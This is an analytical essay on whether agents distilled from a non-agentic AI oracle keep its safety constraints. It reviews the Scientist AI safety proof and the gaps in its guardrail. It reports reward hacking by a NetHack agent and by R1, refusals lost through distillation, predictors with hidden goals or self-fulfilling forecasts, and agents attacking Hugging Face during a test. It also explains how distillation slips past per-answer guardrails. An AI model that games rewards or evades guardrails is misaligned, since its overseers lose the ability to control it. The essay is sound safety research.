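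*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tested this on NetHack, a difficult computer game in which the player explores a dungeon. The judge was Llama 2, a language model that never played the game or saw its screen. It read pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and chose the more promising one or neither. The team fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train an agent.

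The agent achieved a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. Klissarov and colleagues think this is because the judge rewards events that tend to lead to progress later, such as opening a door, which makes it easier for the agent to learn which of its actions helped. Larger versions of Llama 2 produced better agents. The researchers could also change the agent's goal by adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. When they told the judge to prefer players who fight, the agent killed 150% more monsters.

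The agent also cheated in one task, which was to find a game character, also called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. When trained on both the judge's rewards and the task's own reward, it succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a certain mould, eat it to hallucinate, and wait until another monster looked like the oracle, which the game counted as success. Slightly rewording the instruction to the judge produced an agent that went deeper into the dungeon to look for the real character.

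DeepSeek ran into a similar problem when it trained R1. For general questions with no checkable answer, it fitted a reward model to 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. It used the reward model's scores only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well.

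A builder who can keep asking the oracle can partly fix the flaws that the student exploits in the reward model. Whenever the student finds a trick that earns a high reward, the builder can send the resulting situations to the oracle, get honest judgements of them, and refit the reward model. This applies DAgger's idea to rewards. Klissarov and colleagues kept their reward model fixed. The method would work best with an oracle that is accurate and hard to fool, which its designers also want for safety.

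An agent trained with reward labelling still needs an environment to practise in. NetHack is free and restarts in a moment, but a real company can't be restarted after each bankruptcy, so an agent can't practise managing one a million times.

### Simulation

Simulation removes that obstacle, because the oracle supplies the practice ground as well. The student takes an action in an imagined company. The builder's program asks the predictor how likely each possible result is, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and shows it to the student, which acts again. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

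the expected value of Σ over t of γ^t × r_t, where a_t ~ π(· | h_t) and x_{t+1} ~ p(· | h_t, do(a_t))

As before, h is the history, x the observation and r the reward. γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count a little more than late ones, and ~ means "drawn at random from". The forecasts p come from the oracle, and nothing in the formula refers to the real world. A thousand imagined years of 50 weeks each, with ten questions a week, would take half a million answers.

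In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this for the video game Minecraft with a system called Dreamer 4. They first trained a model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict the next frame of video. They then taught it to predict which actions the players took and when they earned rewards. Finally, they froze the main network and trained an agent by reinforcement learning inside the predicted game. The agent did not play the real game until they tested it.

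In 1,000 one-hour test games, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced people need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. An agent that only imitated the recordings made the pickaxe in 11% of games, even though it was built on Google's Gemma 3, a much more extensively trained model. Practice inside forecasts therefore added a good deal to imitation, but the agent was still far less skilled than experienced people.

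Hafner and colleagues designed the network so that its forecasts depend on the agent's actions but never on the agent's task. In effect, they trained an agent with goals inside a predictor that had none. The predictor also needed very few examples of recorded actions to learn their effects. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours came with a record of the players' actions, its forecasts of what actions do were 85% as good as with the full record by one measure, and equally good by another. A model trained almost entirely by watching can therefore predict the effects of actions well enough for an agent to practise in it.

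The model based its forecasts on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. An agent that practises in a flawed simulation may also learn to exploit the flaws. To reduce this risk, Hafner and colleagues trained the model on ordinary play, because training it on selected successes would have made its forecasts too optimistic. They also penalised the agent for straying far from how people play. An earlier Dreamer that practised in the game itself did much better. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but real experience probably still trains an agent better than simulation does, where a builder can get it.

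Hafner and colleagues built their agent as a small addition to the predictor's own network, and it used that network's internal workings. A customer of a sequestered oracle would also lack this access. They would see only the forecasts and would need a separate student model that could interpret them.

### What nobody has tested

No published experiment has trained a student on a general predictor built to be non-agentic. GPT-5 was already working as an agent when Xiao and colleagues recorded it, DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning, and Llama 2's developers had tuned it to human preferences. Students trained on these models may have gained some of their competence at pursuing goals from habits that a non-agentic predictor would lack. Dreamer 4's predictor had no such habits, but it covered only one game. Without the experiment, I can only guess how well each method would work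 with a general non-agentic predictor, but reward labelling and simulation seem less doubtful than imitation of long texts. They need judgements and forecasts, which a predictor is designed to give, while imitation depends on the untested claim that it can also write.

No one has shown that a student can match a much stronger teacher. DeepSeek's students all learned from the same examples, and their AIME scores rose with size, from 28.9% for the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, to 72.6% for one with 32 billion. Even that larger student fell well short of R1 in competitive programming, with a rating of 1,691 against 2,029. An oracle worth sequestering might be further ahead of any open model than R1 was of its students. If most of the oracle's ability didn't transfer to the student, a builder would do better letting the student handle the small, fast decisions and continuing to ask the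 oracle about the important ones. The oracle's owner could then still cut off the agent's access to it.

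## Do the oracle's constraints carry over to the copy?

Suppose the bicycle company's oracle is calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. It also abstains on risky questions. One of the company's twenty possible actions is to bribe a safety inspector, and when the builder asks how well that would work, the oracle gives no answer. The builder trains a student on the oracle's answers and then improves it by reinforcement learning, with sales as the reward. How much of the calibration and abstention the student keeps depends largely on which part of the original system produced them.

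Some constraints are outside the model. The owner decides who may ask questions, keeps a log of them, and can cut a customer off. The guardrail is also outside the model. In Bengio and colleagues' design, it is a layer of code around the predictor that replaces a blocked answer with a "no prediction" symbol.

Other constraints, such as calibration, admissions of ignorance and refusals, are visible in the oracle's answers. A student model can learn these if its training data contain them.

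The remaining constraints come from how the oracle was trained. Bengio's predictor never receives a reward for the effects of its answers, which is the main reason to expect it to have no goals. Its answers don't reveal whether it has goals, since a forecast of 0.97 looks the same whether it comes from a disinterested predictor or from a scheming one that currently benefits from telling the truth.

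### Refusals

The student is a file of weights on the builder's computer, so the owner's log, access limits and guardrail don't apply to it. But the guardrail does leave blanks in the training data. If the builder asks about 20 actions in each of 100,000 situations, and the guardrail blocks one answer each time, 100,000 of the 2 million answers are blank. Training on the blanks teaches the student to leave bribery questions unanswered. If the builder instead deletes them as missing data, the student will still answer such questions, and its answers will probably be quite accurate if it started as an open model trained on text about bribery.

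Keeping the oracle's refusals in the training data doesn't guarantee that the student will refuse, either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three open models safer by training them on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests. On a separate set of harmful requests in ten languages, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1%, but all three students gave more unsafe answers after training than before. The rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma 2, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3, though the rise for Llama 3 was within the noise.

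The team thinks the main cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow new task erases what a model learned earlier. It also suspects that the students amplified o1-mini's own occasional lapses. About a third of o1-mini's replies discussed a sensitive subject carefully and stopped short of anything harmful, instead of refusing outright, and the students may also have learned to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop. When the team removed these borderline replies, the damage shrank, and two of the models became safer than they were at the start. So a student can learn to refuse from another model's replies, but the builder has to choose the examples carefully.

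Harmless data can do as much damage. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger models into smaller ones of the same families using 15,000 ordinary instructions. In one test, the small Gemma model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 16% to 51%. It reached only 19% when they left out the special markers that show where a user's turn begins and ends. But this also made the model less useful, so a builder who cares mainly about usefulness would pick the less safe format. Training on the same instructions without a teacher raised compliance to 53%, which suggests that the small model lost its earlier refusals through the training itself rather than learning harmful behavior from the teacher.

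*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety of three models: R1, the open model Llama 3.3, and the 70-billion-weight student that DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 on R1's worked solutions. The figures are the percentage of responses or conversations that were safe.

| Test | Llama 3.3 (base) | R1 (teacher) | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 51.6 | 46.0 |
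| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 7.4 | 22.3 |
| Abuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 49.6 | 43.2 |
| Deceiving a victim into giving up information | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than its base on all four tests, and less safe than its teacher on two. Results in Chinese were more mixed. According to *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), six of DeepSeek's students were about two percentage points worse than their bases at recognising risky content, but distillation partly reduced how often they gave harmful responses. R1 was not an especially safe teacher, so neither comparison is strong evidence about students of a safe one. The o1-mini experiment is closer to the oracle case, and its results were no more encouraging.

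### Calibration

Calibration has a better chance of surviving. Suppose the oracle gives half of a set of planned shops a 90% chance of success and the other half 50%, and is right about both. A less knowledgeable student can't tell the two kinds apart. If it learns to match the oracle's answers on average, it will say 70% for every shop, and 70% of them will succeed. The student's forecasts are less informative than the oracle's, but they are still calibrated. In general, if x is what the student knows and z is what only the oracle knows, then

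average over z of P(success | x, z) = P(success | x)

This holds only for the kinds of questions in the training data, and only if the outcome doesn't depend on who is acting. For example, the oracle may forecast that a foreign shop has a 90% chance of succeeding under competent managers. If the student assumes the same chance when it manages the shop itself, it will be overconfident.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured a similar mistake. Their teacher and student were the same model, but the teacher could also see extra material, such as a worked demonstration. The student's accuracy on science questions rose from 31% to 49%, while its average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%. It had copied the teacher's certainty without having the material that the teacher could see. When the team replaced the teacher's confidence with the student's own success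 rate over several attempts, the student's average confidence fell to 38%, with an accuracy of about 50%. This left it somewhat underconfident but far better calibrated.

The question is still mostly open for agents. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no paper that checks whether a distilled agent can accurately estimate its chance of completing a whole task. It predicts that calibration will worsen as the agent's errors accumulate.

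### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also learn a trait that its data don't show, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of the rest, and asked it for its favourite animal. When they had told the teacher that it loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

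The original explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. A simplified version is short. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights, and let J be the matrix that turns a small change in weights into a change in outputs. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and δ is

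δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the inputs are only numbers. If the two start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the argument fails.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on small language models and found that it matters a lot but isn't necessary. They counted a student as having picked up the trait if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every untreated student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students picked up the trait, and the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training text in a different order, 19% picked it up, and the median rise was 0.8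 points.

A builder who starts from an open model would therefore pick up few traits of this kind from an oracle's written answers, unless the owner had built the oracle from the same open model. But a predictor gives out probabilities. When the student wrote text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token, the trait passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Most of this transfer seems to have been fairly overt, because the effect shrank sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities.

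Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues' wolf effect nearly vanished when they left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, and it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues trained all the weights and still got transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) did too, using a different method to give the teacher its trait.

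Honesty might pass to students in the same way, but these experiments dealt with favourite animals, trees and colours, which are much simpler traits. Bad traits do seem able to pass. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a misaligned teacher made students misaligned just by scoring their text. *ErrOPD* (2026) found that a teacher's rare errors can reach the student late in training, and only in some runs. Refusals are also rare in most data, so a student might not learn them if the builder stops training early, though *ErrOPD* did not test good behaviour.

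### Is a pure imitator safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the most substantial case for optimism, and it doesn't depend on hidden transfer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept humanity's extinction if they did. An AI that did both would be making a very large error in imitating people, and a good imitator doesn't make errors that large.

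Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer involve some part of the imitator that secretly pursues its own ends. In one, this hidden part imitates people faithfully during training, so that training doesn't change it, and seizes control afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that another part of the network must be doing the imitating. They argue that the hidden part contributes only its approval during training, so training would gradually put its weights to better use. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built.

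The case for safety rests on three assumptions:

1. The examples come from humans.
2. Training rewards resemblance to the examples and nothing else.
3. The imitator is good enough that wildly inhuman behaviour would be an obvious error.

If the student learns from the oracle's forecasts of what a first-rate manager would do, all three may roughly hold. The result might be about as dangerous as a first-rate manager, which is probably acceptable for a bicycle company. But Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, warn in their 2025 proposal that even an AI with human goals could outdo people by running many copies of itself that exchange information quickly. Because these copies would not tire or disagree with one another, they would not be much like a single manager.

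The first assumption fails if the student copies the bicycle program, which always takes the action with the best forecast. Cohen and Hutter consider an imitator whose examples are all optimal plans, and which might therefore learn to plan optimally, along with whatever behaviour that could involve. They doubt that anyone could assemble such examples, because people can't generally recognise an optimal plan. But a good oracle could rank plans, so a builder with access to one could collect examples much closer to optimal than any record of human behaviour. The reassurance drawn from what humans have never done would then no longer apply.

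The second assumption fails once the builder starts rewarding sales, which the builder has a strong reason to do. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to outperform the people it imitates. Cohen and Hutter themselves contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They think regulators will need to restrict the spread of such agents.

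### After training on outcomes

The usual reward in reinforcement learning gives the student an incentive to guess rather than abstain. A correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If the builder subtracts c for each wrong answer, a guess scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With c = 4, the student should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

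Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that training with the usual reward could cut how often models declined to answer unanswerable questions by more than 80%. When they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights declined 85% of the unanswerable problems in one test, up from 8%, but lost five points on a test of school arithmetic. The smallest model they trained hardly improved, so the method may require a reasonably capable model.

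Imitating a model trained this way can also weaken abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked models questions with no definite answer, such as what dose to give a dog of unstated weight. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student and another model trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they started from. They often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in six model families. The models usually detected that information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued anyway. Rewarding them for stopping at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average.

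Calibration also gets worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model solved more competition problems, but its average confidence on them rose from 0.88 to above 0.98 and it became more overconfident. They prove that, unless something in the training keeps the answers varied, the best strategy under such a reward is to put all the probability on one correct solution, which leaves no room to express doubt.

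A builder can prevent this as well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence q and subtracts a Brier score, the squared difference between q and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q = p. The model therefore does best by stating its real chance of being right. Ma and colleagues found that adding such terms to the reward cost some accuracy, and avoided the cost by training the answer and the stated confidence separately.

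The bribe is harder to deal with. Suppose it would raise the chance of meeting the sales target from 60% to 65%. A student that tries it in practice will collect more reward, whatever it learned from the blanks. The builder could penalise the student for straying from its earlier, imitative behaviour, as Hafner's team did in Minecraft. But *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to almost any action, and reinforcement learning exploits that. If the imitator gives the bribe a probability of 1 in 1,000, the usual penalty for always choosing it in that situation is log 1,000, or about 6.9, and a large enough reward will outweigh it. The paper proposes having the imitator ask for help when it is uncertain, which works only if someone is there to help.

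A model that has been rewarded for sales can't regain the oracle's history of never having been rewarded for outcomes. The builder may have lost that history earlier without noticing by starting from an open model, since many of these have already been through reinforcement learning. Training ten students purely by imitation and keeping the one that sells the most bicycles also selects for outcomes. A student that copies the bicycle program may learn to behave like an agent that pursues sales, even if it never receives a reward for them.

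### Which losses are unavoidable?

| Constraint | Does the student have it? | What the builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits, logging, cut-off | No | Set up new ones |
| Guardrail | No | Build another, or keep asking the oracle |
| Refusals and abstention | Only if the data teach them, and often weakly | Choose the examples carefully and reward abstention |
| Calibration | Partly | Reward accurate confidence |
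| No reward or selection for outcomes | Only if neither the base model nor the student ever had any | Give up training on outcomes |

The constraints outside the model can't carry over to the student, because they were never in the answers. The clean training history is also necessarily lost once someone trains or selects the student for results, but builders need to do that only if they want a better agent. Any other constraint is lost because the builder chose to drop it or was careless.

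Builders have a selfish reason to keep the oracle's calibration, because it makes an agent more competent. They will probably drop its refusal to consider bribery, which only removes an option. The most likely copy therefore predicts quite accurately how well a bribe would work and has no constraint against paying it.

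## What does the current safety proof for such an oracle cover?

Nobody has yet built the honest, goal-free oracle assumed so far. The most detailed argument that someone could build one is the case for Scientist AI, a design that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 in a paper without equations. They intended it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build even smarter AI more safely. Bengio then founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. Bengio and colleagues published the mathematics in June 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which they revised in July.

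The proof's main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training accidentally produces a predictor that steers the world towards some harm. Whether that helps against agents that outsiders build depends on what the theorem assumes about the predictor, its training and its guardrail.

### Claims, facts and the Bayesian target

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it learns to write what a person would have written, true or not. The Scientist AI proposal is to rewrite the training data to prevent this. If a supplier claims in a 2025 brochure that its bicycle battery lasts ten years, the record becomes "the supplier claimed in 2025 that its battery lasts ten years", which is true even if the battery fails after two. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

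Whether the battery really lasts ten years then becomes a hidden variable. The design requires the predictor to consider that the brochure may say so because it is true, alongside other explanations such as the supplier's wish to sell batteries. Training therefore gives the predictor practice at judging plain factual statements, even on subjects where nearly all the data are things people said. A user who asks whether the battery lasts ten years gets an estimate of whether it does, rather than text imitating a brochure.

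The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from some initial beliefs and taking all the data into account:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is the data set of n records, and P_0 is the prior, a broad set of initial beliefs that favours simpler causal explanations. The loss J(Q) measures how far a predictor Q is from P_n, and is zero only if Q gives the same answer as P_n to every question. More computing power should bring Q closer to P_n, while more data would improve P_n itself. Bengio and colleagues call P_n honest because only the prior, the data and the question determine its answers. P_n can still be wrong, for instance if the data are misleading.

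### Training that ignores consequences

A system trained to predict well might still learn to influence events to make its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

A predictor could learn the same trick if its developers rewarded it for forecasts that came true after publication. Under consequence-invariant training, developers score a model only against a fixed set of records and never reward or select it for what its answers cause. They may not even choose between two saved versions by comparing how well their forecasts did after release. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers, because the guardrail depends on those forecasts.

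Bengio and colleagues also define this property formally, as a symmetry. If the prior treats two futures as mirror images, like heads and tails, then swapping them should not change how training proceeds. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to 5 from both above and below, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and concede that it is difficult to test from a system's behaviour whether its training met the requirement.

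### The guardrail rule

The guardrail uses the predictor to check the predictor's own answers. The designers first specify a harm, H. For each answer q, the guardrail compares the log-odds of H if the system releases q with the log-odds if it doesn't, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)):

increase = log-odds of Q(H | c, do(release q)) − log-odds of Q(H | c, do(withhold q))

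The context c can include earlier questions. The designers choose a threshold α, and the system returns "no prediction" instead of q if the increase is at least α. With α = 0.05, for example, it withholds any answer that would raise the odds of H by about 5% or more.

LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would add about 3.7 to the log-odds of harm, far above any sensible threshold.

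### Theorem 5.26

This check is only as reliable as the predictor's estimates of harm. A predictor with a hidden goal could report a low risk every time and so let its own harmful answers through. The theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

To define "dangerous", Bengio and colleagues compare a system that answers questions through the guardrail with one that never answers at all. Let a_H(Q) be the amount by which answering raises the log-odds of H over the whole time the system is in use, as judged by the ideal posterior P_n. The predictor Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) is greater than A_safe, a limit that the designers set. Then at every step of training,

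probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. If a vast number of randomly initialised networks were sorted by their loss into narrow bands, the networks in each band would be about equally far from the honest target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. If R_shell were 10^−20 and C_bad were a billion, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 100 billion.

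The board game Go shows why both factors matter. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) supposes that only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and that a player has to find about 100 such moves to win. Random play then wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Yet developers routinely train networks that play Go extremely well, because rewarding wins makes winning networks enormously more common than they would be by chance. The equivalent of C_bad for Go is therefore huge. The paper predicts that C_bad will be small for Scientist AI because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for bringing about H.

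The proof is short. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance of landing in a band times the dangerous share of that band. That share is never more than C_bad × R_shell, and the chances of landing in the bands add up to 1, so the total is also at most C_bad × R_shell. There is little to dispute in the theorem itself, and the open question is whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The paper reports no such experiment.

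### The figure of 0.01^10,000

The paper illustrates how small R_shell might be with the example of a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Causing H takes 100 harmful replies to each user, so the guardrail must wrongly pass 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

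Bengio and colleagues call this an illustration because they chose the 1% arbitrarily and the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of mistakes.

The share could be far larger, because a neural network uses the same weights in every conversation and a single flaw can cause thousands of mistakes. If one predictor in 1,000 failed to recognise slow manipulation as harmful, it might pass all 10,000 replies, and the share would be 0.1%. According to the paper, broad errors of this kind tend to raise the loss and so move the predictor into a different band. But R_shell is the maximum over all bands, so this helps only if such predictors are rare in the other band too. According to the paper's own appendix, the argument can also break down if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. The figure is best read as showing that independent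 mistakes are no threat, not how often a network makes related ones.

### Objections to the programme

A commenter on the online summary of Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal objected that several models of the world might fit the data equally well and still disagree about everything the data leave open. A superintelligent predictor could choose among them without anyone noticing. The Bayesian target largely deals with this because the posterior averages over all the models that fit, so each question has only one correct answer. But a real network only approximates that average and could deviate from it in ways that are hard to detect. The proposal has to rely on the theorem to deal with those deviations.

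The 2026 version also changes how the predictor treats its own influence. The 2025 proposal suggested preventing self-fulfilling predictions by having the predictor forecast a world in which it didn't exist or had no influence. But people ask for forecasts in order to act on them, and doing so would make these forecasts wrong. The new version has the predictor take the release of its answer into account, and relies on training to keep it from exploiting the effects of that release.

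*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on an online forum, makes the more basic argument that correlations alone can't reveal causes, however much data there is, so an AI that never acts can't learn how the world works. This would be a serious problem if the predictor's data came only from passive observation, but they would also include the results of experiments that people have run. A clinical trial is informative about causes no matter who ran it. Where the data don't show which of two things causes the other, the posterior should remain uncertain. Bengio and colleagues also allow ordinary code around the predictor to run searches and gather more information, as long as nobody trains the predictor to steer the world in the process.

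It is harder to be sure that a model's answers reflect what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A second component of the design, the Explainer, proposes explicit statements as reasons for a forecast. The predictor rates each statement, and training penalises it if the ratings are inconsistent with each other. The authors accept that knowledge the model can't put into words could stay hidden, but argue that a hidden process could do harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which the theorem covers. When asked in his talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the hidden variables would drift from the ordinary meaning of their words, and suggested developing tests for this.

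Wiblin reports that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice than in theory, and fear that it will arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, but training a leading model this way would cost billions. Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so the approach is worth trying without a guarantee of success. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't address the concern that the approach will arrive too late.

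The forum post also raises the problem that an oracle's answers could be used to build agents. Its example is that a correct answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to cure it.

### When correct answers do the harm

The theorem lets the designers choose H, so they could set it to "an outsider builds an uncontrolled agent from the oracle's answers". The formula would still hold, but the reason for expecting a small R_shell would no longer apply. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because they have to underestimate harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way. The program that runs the bicycle company does not need these mistakes. It works best when every forecast is right, and so does a student model trained on the forecasts.

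P_n, the ideal predictor, could therefore itself be dangerous by the paper's definition. The predictors in the lowest band answer almost exactly as P_n does, so if P_n is well over the limit and the band is narrow, nearly all of them would be dangerous too, and R_shell would be close to 1. C_bad can't be less than 1, because at step 0 training hasn't yet changed anything. The theorem's upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor would then be about 1, which is true of any probability. Better training would make things worse, since it brings the predictor closer to P_n.

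To rule this out, the authors need a separate assumption, which they call guardrail adequacy:

a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe

Guardrail adequacy means that even a perfectly honest predictor behind its guardrail adds no more than the acceptable amount of risk over the whole time it is in use. The paper doesn't prove this. According to the paper, someone has to check or assume it for each harm and each way of using the system, and an appendix lists it, along with accuracy, as the "irreducible burden" of the safety argument. Guardrail adequacy is a fairly natural assumption if the worry is that the predictor will deceive its users, because an honest predictor has no incentive to hide the danger. But if the worry is that outsiders will build agents, assuming guardrail adequacy means assuming most of what needs to be proved.

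The guardrail would still block some answers that could be used to build agents. If a user asked whether a particular design for an uncontrolled agent would work, an honest predictor would probably predict what the user meant to do with the answer, and the system would withhold it. Questions about bicycle prices reveal much less about what the user intends.

### What the authors leave out

Bengio and colleagues exclude several risks from their safety proof: deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, honest mistakes that don't form a pattern, questions designed to fool the system, and interactions between several predictors. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the data are good enough for P_n to recognise a given danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee"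 and repeats the main exclusions.

Bengio and colleagues recognised from the start that bad actors might turn the predictor into an agent, and in 2025 they proposed guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this. Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematical guarantee doesn't stop bad people from using the AI, and that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail.

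Bengio sounded less worried when a listener at his 2025 talk asked whether a system that predicts agents well already has the capability of agency. He replied that it becomes an agent only if someone asks it what an agent would do, and that this is "under our control". That is true if the owner asks all the questions, but once the system has customers, the customers decide what to ask.

Lu and Bengio's later work, *AI Safety* (2026), combines the predictor with limits on an agent's permissions, independent checks and continuous monitoring. They were responding to a series of incidents, including one in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Overlapping safeguards are a sensible response to such failures, but they work only where an operator installs them, and someone who builds an agentic copy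 may not install them.

### How small risks add up

Even if the guardrail estimates every risk correctly, it judges answers one at a time. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an outsider builds an uncontrolled agent if the oracle never answers anything. The oracle then releases 1,000 answers, each of which adds 0.01 to the log-odds. Assume, purely for illustration, that these increases can simply be summed. The total is 10, which multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000:

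0.000001 × e^(1,000 × 0.01) ≈ 0.022

The risk has gone from one in a million to about 2%, although no answer reached the threshold of 0.05.

Real increases may not add up so neatly, and whether the guardrail then does better or worse depends on how the outsider uses the answers. The guardrail measures the effect of withholding one answer while the system treats all other questions as before. It works well when the harm depends on individual answers, such as the one that gives the crucial step in a toxin recipe. Even if a builder needs ten answers, withholding any one prevents the harm, so the measured increase for each is large and the guardrail blocks it. The guardrail works very badly against distillation, because a student model trained on 100,000 answers would learn practically as much from 99,999. The measured increase for each answer is then close to zero, however large the total effect.

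To fix this, the system would have to keep a running total of the risk its answers add. Telling the guardrail about earlier answers isn't enough. Any risk those answers have already created is there whether or not the system releases the next one, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could combine into a larger risk. They say that anyone who deploys the system must also establish how each answer's added risk relates to the total. If the system runs for a limited time, its designers could then treat A_safe as a risk budget and divide it among the answers, using either a fixed limit for each answer or a running total. They leave other schemes to future work, including one that resets with each episode of use. Resetting would be a mistake here because the outsider keeps the answers from every episode. The budget would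 also have to cover all customers together, since they can pool what they learn.

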